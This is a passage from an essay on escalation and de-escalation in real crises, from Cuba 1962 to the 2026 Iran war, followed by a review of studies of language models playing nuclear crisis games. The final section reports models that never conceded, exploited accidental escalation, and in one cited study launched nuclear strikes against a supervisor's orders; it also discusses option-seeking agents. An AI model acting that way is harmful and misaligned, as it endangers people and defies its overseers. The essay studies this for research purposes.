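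On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow, killing the pilot. Kennedy's advisers had expected to bomb the battery responsible if this happened, but he held off. The same day, American destroyers tried to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, not knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. Neither leader had ordered the most dangerous events of the crisis. In Douglass and colleagues' model, the expected length of the crisis fell as Soviet ships withdrew and mediators went to work, then rose again when the U-2 was shot down.

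The two governments negotiated an end to the Cuban missile crisis. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles from Cuba, and Kennedy promised publicly not to invade the island and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Keeping the second promise secret let Kennedy avoid a visible concession. U Thant, the acting secretary-general of the United Nations, had already asked both sides to pause, which let Khrushchev hold back his ships at the UN's request rather than Washington's. Soviet crews shipped the missiles home within weeks, and the American missiles left Turkey the following April.

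The next crisis did not start higher on the ladder. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct communications link and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests. When they confronted each other again during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the United States raised its nuclear alert level, but not as high as in 1962. But by then the Soviet Union had built many more missiles, so failing to climb down would have done far more damage.

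### Keeping options open in Vietnam

American officials used similar reasoning two years later, with a very different result. In August 1964, after reports of two attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia. The second attack almost certainly never happened. The vote gave Johnson a legal option with few immediate drawbacks, and he used it sparingly at first.

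That November, his officials compared three ways to deal with North Vietnam, which was supporting an insurgency in the South. The United States could carry on as before, bomb the North hard and fast, or increase the pressure slowly while offering to talk. Supporters of the slow course argued that it would let Washington decide at every stage whether to go on, speed up or stop.

Each step created a need for the next. Regular bombing of North Vietnam began in March 1965, and the bombers needed safe airfields, so 3,500 marines landed at Da Nang to guard one. Within a month, Johnson had allowed the marines to go out and attack. North Vietnam also chose to send more regular troops south. By the end of the year, the United States had about 184,000 troops in South Vietnam.

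George Ball, the under secretary of state, had predicted much of this. In October 1964 he warned that once "on the tiger's back", the United States could not be sure of "picking the place to dismount". In July 1965 he told Johnson that heavy American casualties would start a "well-nigh irreversible process", because the country would then feel that it could not stop short of its full aims without humiliation.

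Ball meant that withdrawal would become politically harder, not physically impossible. American ships and aircraft could have taken the troops home in any month of the war. In February 1965 the vice president, Hubert Humphrey, told Johnson that he would never have a politically safer year to change course, because Johnson had just won an election by a landslide. Every soldier who died after that made a withdrawal harder to explain, much as each bid makes it harder to leave Shubik's auction. Johnson's advisers had counted the ability to stop as an option, but had not asked how much harder it would be to use after another year of fighting.

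Johnson limited the bombing in March 1968, and talks began in Paris that May. The parties signed an agreement in January 1973, and the last American combat troops left two months later, eight years after the marines landed. More than 58,000 Americans and far more Vietnamese had died. No outside power was both able and willing to impose a settlement, since the Soviet Union and China were arming the North.

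During the Vietnam War, renewed fighting often began on a higher rung than before. After talks broke down in December 1972, President Richard Nixon sent heavy bombers against Hanoi in the most intense raids of the war. But after the American withdrawal, the United States began the next crisis on a much lower rung. Congress had banned further American combat in Indochina, and American forces did not return when North Vietnam launched its final offensive in 1975.

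### Four days in May 2025

India and Pakistan escalated further in four days than the United States had in its first months in Vietnam. On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India then suspended a treaty on sharing Indus River water, and on 7 May it attacked nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-controlled Kashmir that it described as militant camps.

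India announced at once that it had avoided Pakistani military bases. By limiting its targets, it left Pakistan the option of a limited reply, or even of treating the matter as closed. Pakistan shot down several Indian aircraft, which gave its leaders a success to show the public but also gave India a reason to continue. Both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border, a rung that had hardly existed in their earlier crises. Drones let each government do damage without risking a pilot and probably made it easier to escalate further.

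On 10 May, India struck air bases deep inside Pakistan, including one near the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases. After these attacks, India could no longer stay within the limit it had announced three days earlier. The Rawalpindi strike also came close to an item on Mazarr and colleagues' list, because Pakistan might have mistaken it for an attempt to cripple its nuclear forces.

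The fighting stopped that evening. Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did, and Pakistan thanked him for arranging it. India insists that senior officers of the two armies agreed to it by telephone. Both accounts may be partly true, since American officials had been calling both governments and the officers did speak. The disagreement may have helped, because each government could tell its voters the story that suited it.

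De-escalation was partial. The fighting stopped, but India kept the water treaty suspended and said it had only paused its military operation.

India's opening moves in these crises have become more violent. It mobilised without attacking in 2001, sent soldiers on short raids across the Kashmir frontier in 2016, bombed one site inside Pakistan in 2019 and began with strikes on nine sites in 2025. It did not, however, attack after gunmen killed more than 160 people in Mumbai in 2008. After the 2025 ceasefire, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised a military response to any future terrorist attack. That November, a car explosion in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. India called it terrorism but did not bomb Pakistan in the following weeks.

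### The unfinished war on Iran

Iran, Israel and the United States had come down from several rungs before the war that began in February 2026. Iran and Israel attacked each other's territory directly in 2024. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iran for 12 days, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning. A ceasefire followed almost immediately.

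The next war started higher on the escalation ladder than that one had ended. The first American and Israeli strikes, on 28 February 2026, killed many of Iran's senior officials and commanders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). But enough of the government survived to negotiate, and by June the United States and Iran had signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Vice President JD Vance and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, then opened talks under a deal that allowed two months for negotiation, according to AFP's *'Progress', say mediators, after Iran-US talks towards ending war* (2026).

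The two governments therefore had a way to de-escalate, but neither has followed it to the end. Soon after those talks opened, they had to agree again to stop attacking each other and to let ships pass safely through the Strait of Hormuz, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. In November, several days of talks between Iran and Qatari mediators produced altered proposals but no breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). A week later, Salem (2026), in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, described Trump's clearest indication yet that diplomacy might work.

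The talks were stalled again on 7 December 2026. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said, "There is no trust." ABC News reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes but had not returned to the intense fighting of the first weeks. The United States said it was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran said it controlled the strait and was still claiming attacks on shipping.

Either side could call off its ships or its attacks within a day. But the blockade and the threat to shipping also give each side leverage, so each has a reason to keep them up until the other concedes something. The fighting has also tied the dispute to others. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran ready to restart diplomacy if US agrees to Tehran's demands*, Araghchi wants an interim agreement to end the war in Lebanon as well, so a settlement may need the consent of more parties than the original dispute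 did.

### Third parties and the next crisis

A mediator lets a government give way to someone other than its enemy. U Thant did this for Khrushchev, and Washington may have done it for Pakistan. It helps if the mediator has something to offer or withhold, as the United States does with both India and Pakistan. Qatar can carry proposals between Washington and Tehran but has little power to make either accept them. The United States, which acts as a powerful broker more often than any other country, is itself fighting this war.

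Outside help may also leave more issues unresolved when the next crisis begins. Beardsley and colleagues cite Beardsley's earlier book, *The Mediation Dilemma*, which finds that mediation tends to reduce fighting in the short run but that mediated settlements are more fragile in the long run. A government that expects outsiders to step in may also escalate faster. If Indian and Pakistani leaders now assume that Washington will intervene after a few days, each side may take a risk that it would otherwise refuse, even though Washington may be too busy to help.

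The way a crisis ends seems to affect where the next one begins. In 1962 the Soviet Union removed the missiles that had caused the crisis. The ceasefires of 2025 stopped the fighting in South Asia and Iran but left the underlying disputes unresolved. Leaders had also learned that they could survive a rung they had once feared, though they can't tell from one success whether that lesson is sound or they were lucky.

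Larger samples give no sign that repeated disputes generally lead toward war. In *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0*, Maoz, Johnson and colleagues (2019) tested whether a dispute was more likely to become a war if the same two states had already had many disputes. In their own data, which had 4,548 cases, the number of earlier disputes made no clear difference. In two other versions of the data, disputes between states with more earlier disputes were slightly less likely to become wars. But the test only distinguishes wars from all other disputes, so it would not detect escalation short of war, such as two rivals moving from border raids to bombing each other's air bases.

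Starting a crisis on a higher rung makes the lower rungs harder to use, even if it never leads to war. India can still answer an attack with a short ground raid, as it did in 2016. But voters who watched their air force hit bases across Pakistan may now see a raid as a retreat, and Pakistan may see it as a sign that India's resolve has weakened.

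## What do AI models do on an escalation ladder?

India could still answer an attack with a short ground raid, but outsiders can't tell whether its leaders would seriously consider one. Unused moves are easier to study when the players are large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can write the list of moves, record the model's written reasoning and rerun the same crisis.

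In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) and Gemini 3 Flash (Google) play 21 nuclear crisis games, lasting 329 turns in all. In each game, two players led fictional countries resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One country had more nuclear weapons and the other a much larger army. In three games, a model played against a copy of itself.

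On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose its actual move, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's ladder. The models saw descriptions of the options but not their scores, which ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

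| Kind of move | Number of options | One example |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | 8 | Stop military activities and propose a ceasefire |
| Return to the start line | 1 | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Diplomatic, economic or conventional pressure | 11 | Full-scale assault |
| Nuclear signals, threats and first use | 5 | Limited strike on a military target |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
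| All-out nuclear war | 1 | Attack the capital and population centres |

Payne also built in accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear move, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with a move one to three rungs higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that the escalation was accidental.

### Eight concessions that nobody made

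Payne (2026) writes in *Shall we play a game?* that losing models "escalated or died trying". No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, not even a symbolic gesture. The mildest move any model made was to return to the start line, which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9 per cent of the total.

The models did sometimes become less violent. After a nuclear-level move, the opponent de-escalated on its next turn 25 per cent of the time. After a tactical nuclear strike or anything higher, it did so 18 per cent of the time, though a table in the paper's appendix gives 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases). These rates are low, but to show that nuclear moves made de-escalation less likely, we would also need to know how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves.

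At least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose instructions warned that the enemy was about to strike first. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen a final warning, one rung below. In the other it had chosen a campaign of several battlefield strikes, three rungs below.

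The LessWrong forum critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that the accidents in Payne's paper could only make a move more violent. The accidents happened on 46 turns, and the paper's charts count the resulting moves along with the ones the models chose. This is a fair objection to the totals for nuclear use, but it doesn't explain why the models made no concessions, because accidents could happen only after a model had chosen a nuclear move.

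The models could give ground in eight ways on every turn but never did. A measure such as POWER would count all eight options, since it assumes that an agent will use any move that serves its goal. Anyone who estimated the chance of a retreat from the list of moves would have greatly overestimated it.

The models also never used another useful option, which was to tell an opponent after an accident that they had not meant to escalate. The instructions had prompted them to consider doing so. Some planned to benefit from the confusion instead, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate aggression. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy held back after the U-2 was shot down, which allowed for the possibility that Khrushchev had not ordered it.

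### The steady climber and the late one

Nine of the games were open-ended, with only a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Open-ended games won | Deadline games won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

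Claude won the open-ended games by climbing steadily. It usually did what it had announced on the low rungs, which built trust, but often did more than it had announced on the nuclear rungs. In about two-thirds of all its games it went as far as threatening the enemy's cities, and it never chose all-out war. Stopping there still left something to chance, in Schelling's sense, because each threat against cities carried the usual risk of an accident, and an accidental jump of two or three rungs would have meant all-out war.

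GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost all of them. Payne reports that it often had the stronger nuclear force, but this apparent escalation dominance was useless because its opponents didn't expect it to act. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh.

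GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, compared with 17 per cent of its open-ended games. In one game, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win the rights to a mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It described a nuclear strike as extremely dangerous but launched one and won.

### What the game rewards

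The rules rewarded climbing. On each turn, the side that chose the more violent move usually gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two moves was larger. A model that proposed a ceasefire would therefore lose more ground than one that returned to the start line. A five-point lead ended the game at once, and most games finished this way. The models couldn't see the scores, but they saw the territorial balance every turn and could learn the pattern from it.

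In Fearon's model of bargaining, a deal is possible because war harms both sides and a deal would spare them that harm. Payne's game removes this incentive. Fighting wears down both armies, but only territory decides the winner, and one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. No settlement can improve the result for both sides, and the rules include no negotiated ending. Players could therefore choose to de-escalate, but doing so did not lead to any outcome that a player trying to win would want.

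The rules also left out much of what an attacker would lose in a real nuclear war. They treated all-out nuclear war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn. A side that attacked alone could win before the victim's surviving submarines or bombers could reply. And since nothing followed the last turn, the winner never had to live with ruined cities, a reputation for breaking its word or a world in which nuclear use had become normal. These losses give a patient agent its strongest reasons to stay low on the ladder.

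The instructions also encouraged escalation. One scenario said that allies would defect if the player looked weak. Another warned that defeat would destroy the government and said that "all options must be considered". The first-strike scenario said that success required decisive nuclear action.

Still, the models were free to care about more than winning. A model that gave enough weight to the imagined deaths could have conceded the territory and lost the game. GPT-5.2 seems to have given them some weight, since it tried to keep its strikes away from cities. The lack of concessions is good evidence that these models, with these instructions, put winning or looking strong first, but it is poor evidence of what they would do in a crisis where a concession could bring peace.

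### Does a deadline destroy the value of waiting?

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2 held back in open-ended games because restraint "preserves optionality" when there is always another turn. The theory of options predicts something like this. An option is only worth having if there is time to use it, so an agent gains nothing by saving one on the last turn. In a 15-turn game, an agent that maximizes its options might stay low on the ladder for 14 turns and launch on the last.

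But an agent that only wanted to win could do the same after misjudging its opponent for 14 turns. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2's restraint also did little to keep its options open, since it kept losing ground until the game was over.

The deadline may not have caused the change, because Payne did not run the same crisis with and without one. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power, while the deadline games were about scarce minerals, the survival of a regime, an expected first strike and a military standoff. He acknowledges that he therefore cannot separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. He also reports that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the first-strike story in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline. This suggests that the deadline mattered, but those rounds are not among the 21 games.

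Chupilkin (2026) separates the two with a much simpler experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. Pairs of identical models chose between attacking and doing nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best result for a player was attacking a passive opponent, followed by mutual peace, mutual attack and being the only victim. Every game ended after ten rounds if nobody had attacked, but only some of the players knew this. Attacks ended 65 per cent of the 80 games in which players didn't know the length, and all 80 games in which they did.

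This fits an old result in game theory. In the tenth round, a player has no future peace to protect, so it does better by attacking. Both players can foresee this, so they have nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The models didn't follow it all the way, since they attacked after an average of 1.7 peaceful rounds when the end was known. When it wasn't, the games that ended in an attack nearly always did so in the first round. The known end therefore made an attack certain but tended to delay it, which is at least consistent with a preference for waiting until fewer rounds remain.

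Chupilkin also let some pairs exchange messages. The share of games that ended in an attack fell to 42.5 per cent, even though promises in the messages were not binding. Adding a third player raised the share to 81.3 per cent. Whether a model keeps peace possible therefore depends heavily on how it predicts the others will act, as it does for a government.

### One model in three kinds of test

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a long game. Two international relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered each version of each question five times, giving about 380,000 answers across all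 the scenarios.

The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation. Almost all of these were threats, and each model recommended using a nuclear weapon in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a later and larger model from the same family as the one in Payne's game, recommended no escalation 58 per cent of the time.

This is much more restrained than Payne's tournament, but the difference is smaller than it appears because Payne's 95 per cent is a share of games, and games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, nearly half the games would include at least one.

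The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. On 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. In otherwise identical scenarios, the models recommended nuclear options 31 per cent of the time on average when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear policies. But we can't learn much about a model from a single game, because it may answer differently the next time.

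In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a country on the last move of a ten-round contest. The country had nuclear weapons and its opponent had none, so launching guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was already sure to win without launching. GPT-5.2 launched in all 30 English runs of that version, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched in none.

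GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and its willingness to use nuclear weapons varied enormously.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to decide | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Every move in a long crisis | In 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Every move in a shorter crisis | In every game |
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation in a crisis | In under 2% of escalation answers |
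| Touchent, prompts in English | The last move against a defenceless enemy | In every run |

It is hard to tell from this whether GPT-5.2 is inclined to escalate. It seems to respond strongly to what the game rewards, and Touchent's prompt told it that its leaders expected it to win. The same applies to the restraint Payne saw. If GPT-5.2 had a firm objection to destroying an enemy, that objection should have appeared in a contest that was already won.

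The language of the prompt can change whether a model launches a strike. When victory was already certain, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In another test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. In Japanese, it often raised the moral harm of a strike, which the prompt did not mention. The available moves and their results were the same in both languages, so counting options would not have predicted the difference.

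Four of the nine models launched in more than 80 per cent of the runs of every version, whatever the language. The effect appeared only in models that already held back sometimes, and it may not last in later models. Payne expected newer models to replace the ones he tested quickly, and they have. Touchent's Claude 4.6 models are newer than the one in Payne's tournament, but they faced only a single move, so their results don't show whether they would make concessions over a long crisis.

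### Where the escalation comes from

Earlier models tended to escalate too. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and five co-authors had five models run simulated countries for 14 days, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at the start and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and that nuclear attacks were rare. It also describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

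One good explanation for the unused concessions is that the models repeat patterns in their training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, observe that the classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that strategists have written much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while the doubts they express in private don't reach the training data.

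League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect instead that the games cause the escalation. They put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims and describe any move they liked. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side gained an advantage from new tactical nuclear weapons. But when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and admit that they can't separate the effect of the goal from that of the free choice of moves.

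Their second run is especially relevant to the argument from dominance. The new weapons gave one side more options, but it didn't use this advantage to escalate. It escalated when it had a specific goal that escalation might serve. An agent that values options only as a means to its goals should behave this way, but so would a model that simply follows instructions.

A fixed menu may hide some of the ways models would prefer to de-escalate. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 19 per cent of the answers about escalation. When they did, they usually combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, for example offering diplomacy backed by pressure. Payne's eight concessions were all unilateral. A model might refuse to withdraw alone but agree to a mutual withdrawal.

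Small changes to the instructions can also lead models to use moves they had neglected. Elbaum and Panter rebuilt the 2024 simulation with one small model, Mistral-7B, and asked it to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. The average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, peaceful moves became more common and nuclear attacks disappeared. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by up to 48 per cent. The second drop may be partly because the scale ran from −2 for a peaceful move to 60 for a nuclear attack, so a single stray attack outweighed many peaceful moves.

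Prompt wording can also increase escalation. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out the dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games. All eight escalated more when the prompt suggested the United States might use coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future brought escalation almost back to its usual level.

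Adl and Williams also estimated how much weight each model seemed to give to self-interest, returning favours and injuries, equality, respect for norms and keeping commitments. None of these five weights measures a desire to keep options open, and the other studies don't measure one either. Nobody built any of these systems to maximise options, and none of the studies shows that they do. A model that climbs the ladder may be seeking a stronger position, following its instructions or imitating Herman Kahn, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

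### An experiment that could tell

A direct test would need a game in which keeping options open and using force sometimes require different moves. Payne's game can't clearly separate the two, because violence wins territory and territory wins the game. League and Dawson propose fixing the model version and the scenario, and varying whether the model has a goal and whether it picks from a menu. The following design keeps the single model and scenario but adds a way to measure options.

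Suppose a model leads a country in a crisis and will later have one of six equally likely goals, such as reopening trade, freeing prisoners or gaining a province. It must first choose to hold or climb, against an opponent that follows a fixed script. Holding leaves five of the goals achievable and climbing leaves three. The model then pursues its goal and scores 1 if it achieves it.

If the model hasn't yet been told its goal, holding is worth 5/6, or 0.83, and climbing is worth 3/6, or 0.50. A bonus of 0.2 for climbing raises its value to 0.70, so a model that keeps options open as a means to its goal should still hold. But if the model is told from the start that its goal will be achievable either way, holding is worth 1 and climbing is worth 1.2, so it should climb. If it still holds, it gives up 0.2 to keep other goals achievable, though it has no use for them.

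It might also hold because it dislikes violence. To check this, researchers can reverse the board so that climbing leaves five goals achievable and holding leaves three, perhaps because the climb secures a harbour that most of the goals require. The bonus now goes to holding. Each kind of agent leaves a different pattern across the four versions:

| What drives the model | Goal unknown, holding keeps more options | Goal unknown, climbing keeps more options | Goal known, holding keeps more options | Goal known, climbing keeps more options |
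|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options as a means | Hold | Climb | Climb | Hold |
| Options for their own sake | Hold | Climb | Hold | Climb |
| Dislike of violence | Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Preference for force | Climb | Climb | Climb | Climb |

Real models will probably behave less consistently, so the test should also vary the size of the bonus. An agent that wants options as a means and doesn't know its goal should give them up once the bonus exceeds 0.33. If a model gives up its options for 0.05, it hardly values them, whatever it writes about flexibility in its reasoning. Varying the bonus would also answer part of Thorstad's objection that a preference for more options doesn't show how much an agent would sacrifice for them.

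Researchers could test separately for the counting problem by splitting one outcome on the higher rung into ten that differ only in name, such as ten patterns of destruction in the same ruined city. A model that then climbs more often is counting labels, while one whose choices don't change is at least ignoring differences that hardly anyone would care about.

Researchers could run each of the four versions 100 times, then repeat the runs in other languages and with the moves in a different order to see how much of the result comes from the prompt. They should keep the story the same when they add a deadline, which Payne's tournament did not do. In the version without a deadline, each turn could have a small chance of being the last, and losses and broken promises could carry over to the next crisis.

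Researchers should start with the scripted opponent because they can then calculate the value of every move exactly. They could later replace it with a second model, though this would make the calculations much less certain. Holding bombers ready might keep several goals achievable against the script, but lead a nervous opponent to attack before the model has learned which goal to pursue.
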